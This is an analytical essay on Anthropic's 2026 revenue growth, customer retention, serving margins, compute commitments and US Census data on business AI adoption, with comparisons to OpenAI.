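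The surge also ended too soon for the new contract terms to be its main cause. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, more than a third of the old contracts had not yet renewed at the end of June 2026, when growth dropped. Higher bills can push existing customers past a spending threshold, but they are unlikely to explain the jump that Ehsan reports, from about 950 customers spending at least $100,000 a year to 11,900 within twelve months. The new terms were probably a minor cause of growth in early 2026.

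OpenAI's revenue growth gives some support to the price explanation. The company moved Codex to token prices in April 2026, and its growth rose in the following quarter, as Anthropic's had. If the November models had been the only cause, we might have expected growth at both companies to speed up that winter. But OpenAI also had new models and lower API prices by the summer, and two companies are too few to separate these effects. OpenAI also earns much more of its revenue from consumers than Anthropic does, so a surge in Codex sales would have been harder to see in its total revenue.

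Higher token prices explain even less of the surge. Prices would have had to rise 2.6 times by the second quarter to account for all of it, and the more expensive models that Willison pointed to in May came too late to affect the first quarter. By the third quarter, prices were falling. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue compared with the second quarter. Without these price cuts, growth would have been 52 percent instead of 47, so they account for only a small part of the slowdown from 144 percent.

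A shortage of computing capacity is harder to rule out. If Anthropic had been turning customers away in 2025, new capacity could have raised sales even if demand hadn't changed. Figures from Sacra imply that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by about 64 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue grew by 144 percent, and by 78 percent in the third, when revenue grew by 47 percent. That isn't what we would expect if sales simply followed capacity.

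But spending is a poor measure of capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion of the total on short-term computing, which cost much more than computing under long contracts. If short-term computing cost twice as much, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, capacity rose by only about a third. Anthropic also used some of the computing to train models rather than serve customers. So a shortage of computing could have held back sales in the summer, but there is less reason to think that its easing caused the spring surge.

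New products could have contributed too. The Next Web attributes the growth to demand for coding and later for Mythos, a model used in cybersecurity. Cowork extends the kind of agent used for programming to office work, but subscriptions to it can't have driven most of the growth. All subscriptions together brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21 percent of revenue, according to Sacra. But companies also pay for their staff's use by the token, and those sales could include a good deal of office work. If so, the surge would be evidence for agents in general more than for coding agents.

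That leaves better models as the most likely main cause, partly because the alternatives look too small. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) also provides some direct evidence, finding that models no more than six months old supply more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. But customers tend to move to the latest version whatever their original reason for buying, so a company that releases models often would have a high figure even if none of them had attracted new business.

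The slowdown is also informative, because if good models increase revenue, disappointing ones should reduce it. Williams (2026) calls the reason for slower growth in the third quarter the biggest open question about the company's finances in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Mowshowitz mostly blames the models. He says that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that Fable had problems over data retention. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. Growth slowed between the second and third quarters of both 2025 and 2026, but two years are too few to establish a seasonal pattern.

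This account fits both Anthropic's surge and its slowdown, but people can easily find fault with a model after its sales disappoint. A stronger test would record programmers' opinions of each new model in its first week, before anyone knew the revenue, and then check whether those opinions predicted sales.

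## Do customers stay, and do they spend more?

Customers who were already paying Anthropic in the year to September 2025 spent about nine times as much in the following year, and they seem to have accounted for roughly two-thirds of the company's growth. This is strong evidence that many of them found more uses for its models, but weaker evidence that most of them stayed, because total spending can rise even when many customers leave if a few others spend far more.

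### How half the customers can leave unnoticed

Suppose ten customers each paid a company $100 last year, for a total of $1,000. This year five have left, two pay the same, one pays less and two pay much more.

| Customers | Each paid last year | Each pays this year | Counted in net retention | Counted in gross retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
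| 1 | $100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 1 | $100 | $300 | $300 | $100 |
| 1 | $100 | $700 | $700 | $100 |
| All 10 | | | $1,250 | $450 |

Net revenue retention is 125 percent, which would please most software companies, even though half the customers have left. Gross revenue retention is only 45 percent because it excludes increases in spending. Neither figure includes customers who joined during the year. If the biggest spender paid $8,450 instead of $700, net retention would be 900 percent and gross retention would still be 45 percent.

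### Anthropic's 900 percent

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent as of 30 September 2026 in both its original and amended prospectuses, according to Rijo. This means existing customers were paying about nine times what they paid a year earlier, as *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German site Finanzen.net, explains.

Companies calculate net retention in different ways. Some compare a month or quarter with the same period a year earlier, others compare whole years, and some leave out small accounts. Adding capefearadvisors' figure of $197 million for the last quarter of 2024 to revenue for the next three quarters gives Anthropic $2.7 billion for the year to September 2025. If Anthropic compares whole years and includes all customers, those customers would have spent nine times that, or $24.7 billion, in the following year. Total revenue that year was $35.3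 billion, so existing customers would account for about 70 percent of revenue and 67 percent of the growth.

Comparing the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 instead gives 71 percent of the growth, so the choice of period hardly matters. The result could change a lot if the 900 percent figure leaves out small accounts. If it covered only large accounts that had supplied half of the earlier revenue, those accounts would have supplied only 35 percent of the later year's revenue.

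The figure is less surprising next to Anthropic's total growth. Revenue grew almost 13-fold between the two years, so net retention across all customers would have been nearly 1,300 percent if no new customers had joined. In June, before the prospectus showed cohort data, PitchBook, which sells data and research to investors, estimated net retention at 140 to 170 percent and called the lower number conservative. That range is very good for an ordinary software company, but even 170 percent would have meant that customers who had joined at least a year earlier supplied only about 14 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and newer customers supplied the rest.

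*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the 900 percent to customers starting small and then spending more. That is probably a large part of it, but comparing whole years may exaggerate the increase. A company that signed up in July 2025 and paid $10,000 a month would have spent $30,000 in the year to September 2025 and $120,000 in the next. Its net retention would be 400 percent even though its monthly spending never changed. Comparing single months or quarters mostly avoids this problem.

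Price increases also raise net retention. Anthropic's move from seats that included usage to token prices affected the existing customers whose spending net retention measures. But even if the new terms had doubled every existing customer's bill, their usage would still have had to rise 4.5 times to account for the rest of the increase.

It's hard to tell how many customers left, because Sacra's summary of the amended prospectus gives net retention but neither gross retention nor cohort figures. Before the filing, the analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that he wanted to know how many people were "consistently paying the same amount", which is close to what gross retention measures. The high net figure makes very heavy losses less likely. If the customers behind half of the earlier revenue had left, the others would have had to spend 18 times as much as before. Such an increase is possible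 for a company that began with a small trial, but much less likely for one that already had hundreds of programmers using the product.

The customers counted in the 900 percent net retention figure had all started by the end of September 2025, so the November models can't have attracted any of them. The models may well be why those customers spent so much more. To show that, we would need the same figure for a year earlier, because Anthropic's revenue was already growing about tenfold a year and net retention may have been just as high then.

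Customers who arrived with the November models matter most for the claim of product-market fit. The earliest of them reached one year as customers only in November 2026, after the period the amended prospectus covers, so the thresholds of 70 percent gross retention and 100 percent net retention can't be applied to them yet. Among earlier customers, Anthropic's net retention was far above 100 percent.

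### How many customers the growth depends on

More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. They brought in $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, according to Sacra. That is an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26 percent, averaging roughly $230 each, slightly less than a year of the $20 monthly plan.

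Spending is still concentrated among the larger customers. Rijo reports more than 1,900 customers spending over $1 million and about 250 spending over $10 million. The remaining 10,000 or so large customers each spent less than $1 million, so together they spent at most about $10 billion. The 1,900 therefore spent at least $16 billion, or about 45 percent of all revenue.

The five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10 percent. In August 2025, two customers reportedly accounted for 30 percent. Dependence on the biggest buyers also fell during 2026. Sacra's figures imply that the top five accounted for 21 percent of third-quarter revenue, down from about 29 percent in the first half if they were the same five companies throughout.

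This suggests that the five biggest customers had almost stopped increasing their spending by the summer. If their share was also 29 percent in the second quarter, they spent only about 6 percent more in the third quarter, while everyone else spent 64 percent more. Because these figures are rounded, the top five's spending could also have been flat. That would fit the cutbacks at Microsoft and Meta, two of Anthropic's biggest customers. Growth in the other customers' spending slowed less sharply, from about 144 percent in the second quarter, on the same assumption, to 64 percent in the third.

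Anthropic nevertheless fails the test for widespread demand over those nine months. The test required the ten largest customers to supply less than 25 percent of revenue, and the top five alone reached that level. In the third quarter, Anthropic would have passed only if the next five customers averaged less than about $136 million each. The top five averaged about $710 million. Anthropic may have come close that quarter, and revenue from smaller customers was clearly still growing.

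Anthropic's sales channels are more concentrated than its customers. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces bring in nearly half of its revenue and accounted for 58 percent of the money customers owed it, as Lorica notes. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts the marketplaces' share of revenue at only 11 percent in 2023. Thousands of businesses buy through them, so Anthropic doesn't depend on just three customers. But the cloud companies also sell rival models, and a business that buys Claude there can try one without finding a new supplier.

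The growth may also depend heavily on coding. Business users of Claude who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*), while Willison's moderately heavy coding use would have cost about $1,200 a month. Spending on office workers could therefore grow a great deal, but Lorica doubts that it will grow as spending on programmers has. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may write more of it, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims.

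### Customers who can leave at any time

Most of Anthropic's customers have made little or no commitment to keep buying. Pay-as-you-go use brought in 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

At the end of September, customers had contracted to pay Anthropic $13.8 billion that it had not yet booked as revenue. That equals less than 11 weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace, and some of it may be spread over several years. The total had risen by $3 billion since June, when it equaled about 12 weeks of sales, but revenue grew faster. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years, but so far these deals haven't kept up with the growth in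 uncommitted spending.

Anthropic's revenue is harder to forecast as a result, but past spending is better evidence of demand. Customers that pay by the token have to keep using the product for their spending to continue, unlike those on annual contracts, and the 900 percent comes largely from customers that pay by the token. Their bills still don't show whether the use was worthwhile, particularly where managers rewarded staff for using more tokens.

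### New models and old customers

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months. Azhar, who also sells investment research on AI companies, concludes that new models seem to be "key to igniting growth". Lorica infers that each expensive generation of models has to earn back its cost quickly, before customers move on to the next.

Fast growth explains much of the 80 percent. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion, all of it from models released before April. If customers had kept spending that much on those models and used newer ones only for additional work, the newer models would still have supplied 72 percent of third-quarter revenue, because total revenue had grown so much. For the share to reach 80 percent, spending on the older models had to fall by 28 percent over two quarters. It may have fallen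 much further, since the true share could be well above 80 percent, but the 80 percent figure alone doesn't show a mass move from old models to new ones.

It also doesn't show whether customers are loyal to Anthropic. A company that uses Claude for everything and upgrades with every release would spend nearly all its AI budget on new models, and so would one that tests every supplier's latest model and happens to pick Claude this time. The two would behave differently only when a competitor released something better.

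Some customers have little choice about upgrading because, as Rijo explains, Anthropic's filing warns that it retires older models on which customers have built their systems. Customers may also upgrade to save money. Anthropic claims that a task costs about 40 percent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. If so, a customer who upgrades would have to do about two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before.

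The summer of 2026, when Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind OpenAI's, was a better test of loyalty. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, when it should have fallen if customers cared only about having the best model at the time. Evidently, either many customers stayed or Anthropic gained new work faster than it lost old work. But revenue barely grew between July and September, so we shouldn't assume that customers would stay through a much longer weak period.

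The age of the models also bears on Andreessen Horowitz's "glass slipper" argument, which predicts that customers settle on the first model to solve a long-standing problem for them. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and it impressed programmers that winter. By the third quarter of 2026, it was one of the older models that together brought in less than 20 percent of the company's revenue. If its users settled, they settled on Claude Code or Anthropic and moved to each new model as it came out. That loyalty is worth much more to a seller than loyalty to a model that is soon out of date.

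### Leaving one supplier for another

Card payments provide some evidence about cancellations that doesn't come from the AI companies. Ramp sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, so it can see which of its customers pay for AI and when they stop. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that about 4 percent of businesses cancelled their subscriptions or contracts each month, at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If that rate held steady, about 61 percent of customers would remain after a year.

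This is below the 70 percent threshold, but the threshold is for revenue, and small customers probably cancel more often than large ones. Ramp's data may also overstate departures, because a business that starts buying Claude through Amazon might look as if it had cancelled. But a business that cuts its spending by 90 percent without closing its account doesn't count as leaving.

Ramp concluded from the nearly identical cancellation rates that businesses were not replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, since otherwise more of them should have been cancelling OpenAI. Ramp also found that about 79 percent of Anthropic's customers were paying OpenAI as well, so most of them seemed to have added a supplier. This is good evidence that businesses were not closing OpenAI accounts in large numbers, but it can't rule out a shift in spending. A company that moves from spending $10,000 a month at OpenAI to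 $9,500 at Anthropic and $500 at OpenAI has mostly switched, yet it appears in Ramp's data as a customer of both.

Signs of switching had increased by the spring. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), the share of its businesses paying Anthropic rose to 34.4 percent in April, while the share paying OpenAI fell to 32.3 percent. Of those paying either company, 52 percent paid both. These figures imply that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, down from 79 percent in what appears to be an earlier month. A larger share of Anthropic's customers therefore paid Anthropic but not OpenAI, either because they had dropped OpenAI or had never used it.

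Ramp also reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. This is hard to reconcile with Ramp's earlier finding of no switching, unless behaviour changed quickly or Ramp counted something different, such as businesses that moved most of their work but kept both accounts.

Ramp didn't expect Anthropic's lead to be secure. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* pointed to frequent outages and argued that Anthropic would lose customers if firms sought cheaper models for simpler tasks. Ramp makes money by helping companies control spending, which gives it a reason to emphasise waste. But the warning was reasonable, since Uber did send simpler tasks to cheaper models later in the year.

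Cursor, one of the two customers that supplied so much of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, may be a more serious warning for Anthropic than any of the survey figures. Sacra reports that Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download and adapt. Cursor needs AI as much as ever, but it can now do some of the work without paying Anthropic for tokens. Anthropic also gives customers a reason to leave when it launches products that compete with theirs, as it did with the legal software company Spellbook.

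### Leaving AI altogether

A business that switches from Claude to Codex stops paying Anthropic but still pays for AI, so any one supplier's retention rate understates how many customers stay with AI. Ramp's figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also pay OpenAI, customers cancel each supplier at 4 percent a month, and cancelling one doesn't affect the chance of cancelling the other. After a year, 61 percent of Anthropic's original customers would still be paying Anthropic, but about 80 percent would still be paying at least one of the two.

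The decisions are probably connected, but it isn't clear in which direction. A business that gives up on AI will cancel both accounts at about the same time, which would lower the 80 percent. One that cancels Anthropic because it prefers OpenAI is unlikely to cancel OpenAI, which would raise it. Some of those who leave both will have gone to Google or to a cheaper model. Ramp acknowledges in its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) that its customers are keener on technology than most American firms, so other businesses may be quicker to give up.

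Many companies had reasons to consider abandoning AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which Bain, a consulting firm that advises businesses on AI, concluded that "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". But Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew by 48 percent in the third quarter, when widespread departures should have hurt sales across the industry. Other customers' spending could have made up for those who left, but there is no sign yet that companies are leaving in large numbers.

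Consumers also seem to be staying with AI, at least while it is free. According to Sacra, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion in August. If a tenth of them had been leaving each month, OpenAI would have had to attract or win back well over 600 million people in those six months to reach a billion. A product this large can't replace heavy losses with new users for long, because it would run out of new people to sign up.

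In February, only 5.6 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying subscribers. Growth in weekly users doesn't show whether these subscribers stay, since someone who cancels can keep using the free version and still count as a weekly user.

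## Do customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them?

Anthropic's customers pay far more than it costs to serve them, and in the second quarter of 2026 they also paid for training new models. OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter.

A purchase shows only that the customer thinks the product is worth at least its price, which may be less than it costs to provide. Suppose a coding agent costs $50 a month per user to run and sells for $20. A million subscribers would prove there is demand at $20, but perhaps only 100,000 of them would pay $50. Usage and retention could look excellent until investors stopped covering the monthly loss of $30 per user.

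Whether a price is subsidised depends on which costs it has to cover. The cost of serving customers rises with use because the model has to run for each request, but training a model costs the same however many people use it. AI companies also sign contracts for computing capacity years in advance, and they may have to pay for it even if their customers have left. A company that loses money on serving loses more with every sale, while one that profits on serving but spends the profit on training may only need more customers to break even.

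### The $200 subscriptions

Willison paid $100 a month for each of his two subscriptions, and in thirty days he used tokens worth $1,199.79 at API prices through Anthropic's Claude Code and $980.37 through OpenAI's Codex. The companies' costs may be much lower than those prices. Anthropic made money on him if serving his requests cost less than 8.3 percent of the API price.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving customers therefore cost at most $3 billion, or 18 percent of revenue. The margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is consistent with this if it means the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

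Even so, we can't tell whether Anthropic lost money on Willison. Subscriptions bring in about 21 percent of its revenue, and pay-as-you-go use brings in the rest. If the average subscriber uses only as many tokens as the subscription would buy at API prices, serving costs about 18 percent of those prices, and Willison's Claude use cost Anthropic about $216. If the average subscriber gets as good a deal as he does, Anthropic is serving many more tokens for the same money, so serving costs about 5 percent of API prices and his use cost $65. To know which is closer, we would need Anthropic's cost per token and data on how much subscribers use, including those who pay but rarely use Claude.

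Subsidised subscriptions could distort usage figures much more than revenue figures. In the second case, subscribers would use about three-quarters of all tokens but provide a fifth of the revenue.

### Anthropic's results

The table shows Anthropic's results in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures. The first-half totals come from Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Downing and Rijo.

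| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |
| Net loss | 14.4 | 66.3 | 23.3 |

Anthropic passes the test of earning more revenue than it spends running its models for two quarters in a row. Even after subtracting all its computing costs, including training and free use of Claude, it has $6 billion left in the second quarter and $7.1 billion in the third. The cloud companies' commission, about 8 percent of revenue, would reduce these amounts to roughly $5 billion and $5.7 billion.

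Before the filing, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying customers, at about 44 percent for the second quarter. A figure that low is about right only if those costs include all of Anthropic's computing and the cloud companies' commission. The margin was much higher when counting only the cost of serving customers.

But Anthropic can hardly stop training, because more than 80 percent of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. If it stopped, customers would probably move to better models elsewhere, and its serving margin would not last long. Operating profit is therefore a stricter and more useful test than the serving margin, since it counts training and salaries as costs. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

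Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's total, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. If the short-term computing cost 50% more than computing under long contracts, the extra cost was about $1.7 billion. In that case, either the extra cost or the donation charges alone would have been enough to turn a profit into a loss.

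### What "adjusted" leaves out

Nolan explains that Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out donation charges and the shares it gives to staff. The margin still includes the cost of training. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that these shares were worth $1.1 billion in the third quarter, nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's spending on staff. Excluding the shares and the $2 billion in donation charges turns the operating loss into a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue.

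Leaving out the donations seems reasonable for judging whether customers pay enough, because they aren't a cost of supplying the product. Leaving out the shares is harder to justify, because employees would presumably want more cash without them. Counting the shares as a cost and leaving out only the donations gives a profit of $1.4 billion, or about 8 percent of revenue. That is almost the same as the second-quarter operating margin, if that quarter had no similar donation charge. The business may therefore have deteriorated less over the summer than the headline loss or the fall in the adjusted margin suggests.

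The net losses are much larger, but they have little to do with customers. They come mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth the same amount. If the value of the shares quadruples, the note is worth about $4 billion, and the company may have to record the extra $3 billion as a loss. No cash leaves the company, but the other shareholders will own a smaller part of a more valuable business.

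Anthropic therefore had its largest net loss in the quarter when it first made an operating profit. capefearadvisors points out that the investor records a gain where the company records a loss. Amazon, which had bought $8 billion of Anthropic's notes, reported a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on its stake in Anthropic. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice, and stresses that the business brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half.

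*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) instead attributes Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter largely to computing costs. That can't be right, because the company's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, only slightly more than its revenue.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. These figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on company documents. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150 percent in the second quarter to −109 percent, but its loss grew by $0.8 billion because costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

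OpenAI's 2025 accounts look similar, with revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The net loss was larger, at $60.4 billion, again because of changes in the value of convertible notes and similar investments. About half of the costs were payments to Microsoft.

The different treatment of cloud sales explains little of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, because it affects OpenAI's revenue but not its loss in dollars. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 40 percent, the difference between the $70 billion and $50 billion run-rates, still leaves a margin of about −78 percent.

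These losses include the cost of training models and of serving hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free, so they don't show that OpenAI loses money on each paying customer. Its coding agent could be profitable even while the company loses billions. But OpenAI has disclosed nothing that shows the agent is profitable, so the evidence that customers pay enough comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

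### Paying for the computing on order

Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, when it amended its prospectus on 2 November. About $69.8 billion of this is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Another amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due by the end of 2030 to $451.6 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

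In the third quarter, about 58 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue went on computing and 27 cents on the other costs counted in the adjusted margin, leaving 15 cents. If those other costs stay at 27 cents per dollar, Anthropic can spend up to 73 cents on computing and still break even.

| Period | Commitments due per year ($ billion) | Annual revenue to break even ($ billion) | Annual revenue for a 15% margin ($ billion) |
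|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70 | 96 | 120 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 116 | 159 | 200 |

In October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. To break even, it has to average nearly a fifth more than that over the first twelve months and about twice that over the following three years. These targets would be demanding for most companies but are modest for one that has been growing roughly tenfold a year. They are also far below the $345 billion or more that PitchBook thought Anthropic's valuation required by 2030.

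But if revenue stayed at October's pace until the end of 2030, Anthropic would have about $251 billion for computing, $196 billion less than it has committed to spend. The $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would still leave it about $50 billion short, before counting any money from its stock market listing.

Anthropic could cancel some of the orders. About $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that are cancellable or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance or a site, but only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first year. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175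 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. Anthropic may also buy more short-term computing, so the revenue figures in the table are probably too low.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much demand there will be. He said it plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which growth should exceed about nine times in ten. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors. That caution may explain the expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. But a 10th-percentile forecast depends on estimating the whole range of outcomes well, and few people have predicted this market well.

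Borrowing could also carry Anthropic through a bad year. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the company's expansion. Broadcom, one of its suppliers, has also agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip-leasing deal if Anthropic defaults. This support makes computing easier to obtain, but customers still have to pay for it eventually.

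### Price cuts and cheaper computing

Pessimists expect competition to push prices down faster than costs. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and Anthropic's cuts and discounts took about $600 million, or 3.4 percent, off its third-quarter revenue. With the same costs and usage, a 15 percent price cut would have wiped out Anthropic's adjusted profit. Losing 15 percent of its business would have done the same if it couldn't reduce its costs, which is why Kahn worries about fixed computing bills and customers who can leave.

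Optimists reply that use will grow and serving will get cheaper. Anthropic's serving margin gives it a good deal of room to cut prices. If serving costs 18 cents for each dollar of revenue, a 20 percent price cut reduces the margin from 82 cents to 62, and use has to rise by 32 percent to make up for it. If serving costs also fall by 20 percent, the required rise is only 25 percent. In the third quarter, extra use easily outweighed Anthropic's price cuts.

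Expensive computing hurt Anthropic more that quarter than lower prices did. If computing had taken the same share of revenue as in the second quarter, the company would have spent about $1.7 billion less on it, nearly three times what the price cuts cost. This supports the optimists, since Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper capacity as new data centres open. Dina reports that TechCrunch thought the fall in revenue per dollar of computing was probably temporary. But Anthropic will also be paying for far more computing by then, and cheaper capacity won't save it money if it goes unused.

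Williams thinks Anthropic could easily pay for its commitments if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation. October's growth makes saturation look less likely, though quarterly growth had slowed sharply just before that.

A price war would also make the evidence for product-market fit harder to interpret. If customers leave Anthropic for a cheaper OpenAI model, they may be choosing a price that OpenAI can offer only while investors cover its losses. Their departure would hurt Anthropic, but it wouldn't show that they were unwilling to pay what a coding agent costs to run.

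## Did use by firms and workers in general change?

Use of AI by American firms and workers kept growing after November 2025, but that month was not a general turning point. The share of workers using generative AI in their jobs rose slightly more slowly over the next two quarters than over the previous year. Growth among firms probably picked up, but not until spring 2026. One widely watched figure nearly doubled in November 2025, but only because the US Census Bureau had changed the question behind it.

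### How a new question created a turning point

The main source on AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a sample of 1.2 million, so each receives it once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". From 17 November, it asked about use "in any of its business functions".

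A builder who used ChatGPT to write adverts could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* says that even a software company might not have known how to answer the old one, because it doesn't make goods as a factory does. Uses outside production are common. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that 35 percent of EU firms with AI use it for marketing and sales, while about 21 percent use it for production.

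*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share answering yes under the old wording rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The first survey with the new wording gave 17.3 percent, according to figures compiled for Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That survey ran from 3 to 16 November, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Anyone who joined the two series without checking the wording would see a large structural break in the same month that programmers were talking about. The rate would appear to grow by 73 percent in six weeks, compared with 68 percent in the whole year to September 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

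Hardly any of the 7.3-percentage-point jump in the measured rate over those six weeks reflected a real increase in AI use. *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, by Poleg, reports that the old series had been rising by 4.4 points a year. At that pace, it would have gained about half a point in six weeks.

The two series don't overlap, so joining them requires an assumption about how their answers are related. Multiplying the old figures by 1.65 makes them meet the new ones in mid-November and raises the pace before the change to about 7.3 points a year, or 1.7 every twelve weeks. The other option, adding 6.8 points to every old figure, leaves the pace at 4.4 points a year, or 1.0 every twelve weeks.

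The averages below each cover six surveys under the new wording, so every group of businesses counts once.

| Twelve weeks ending | Firms using AI | Rise since the previous twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points |

The first rise, of 1.0 points, is below the earlier pace if the old series is adjusted by multiplying it by a factor, and equal to that pace if it is adjusted by adding a constant. Neither method shows growth speeding up in the first months after the November models. Both show faster growth by the summer, although three rises are too few to establish a new trend. Some firms may have needed half a year to act on what their programmers found in January, but the Fable models and other 2026 releases could explain a summer acceleration just as well.

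A surprise should lead firms to use AI more than they had planned. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that firms surveyed by the Bureau from November 2025 to January 2026 expected the adoption rate to reach 22 percent within six months. At the end of June it was 21.7 percent. Firms had also forecast their use well a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). So the growth of early 2026 was roughly what managers were planning that winter. By early October, however, the rate was 24.6 percent, above the 20 to 23 percent that firms surveyed between December and May had expected for the following six months.

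If there was an earlier turning point, it came well before November. Poleg fitted two straight lines to the old series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg chose the date that best fit the data and rightly calls the result exploratory, because growth that increased gradually, with no turning point, would produce a similar result.

The Bureau changed its wording again on 19 October 2026. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", which it says was formerly called AI, and gives new examples, including marketing and coding. The measured rate went from 24.6 percent to 24.2 and then 25.0. If the summer's trend had continued, the last two figures would have been about 25.0 and 25.4. The shortfall is no larger than the series' usual fluctuations, but a careful comparison should still stop at 4 October.

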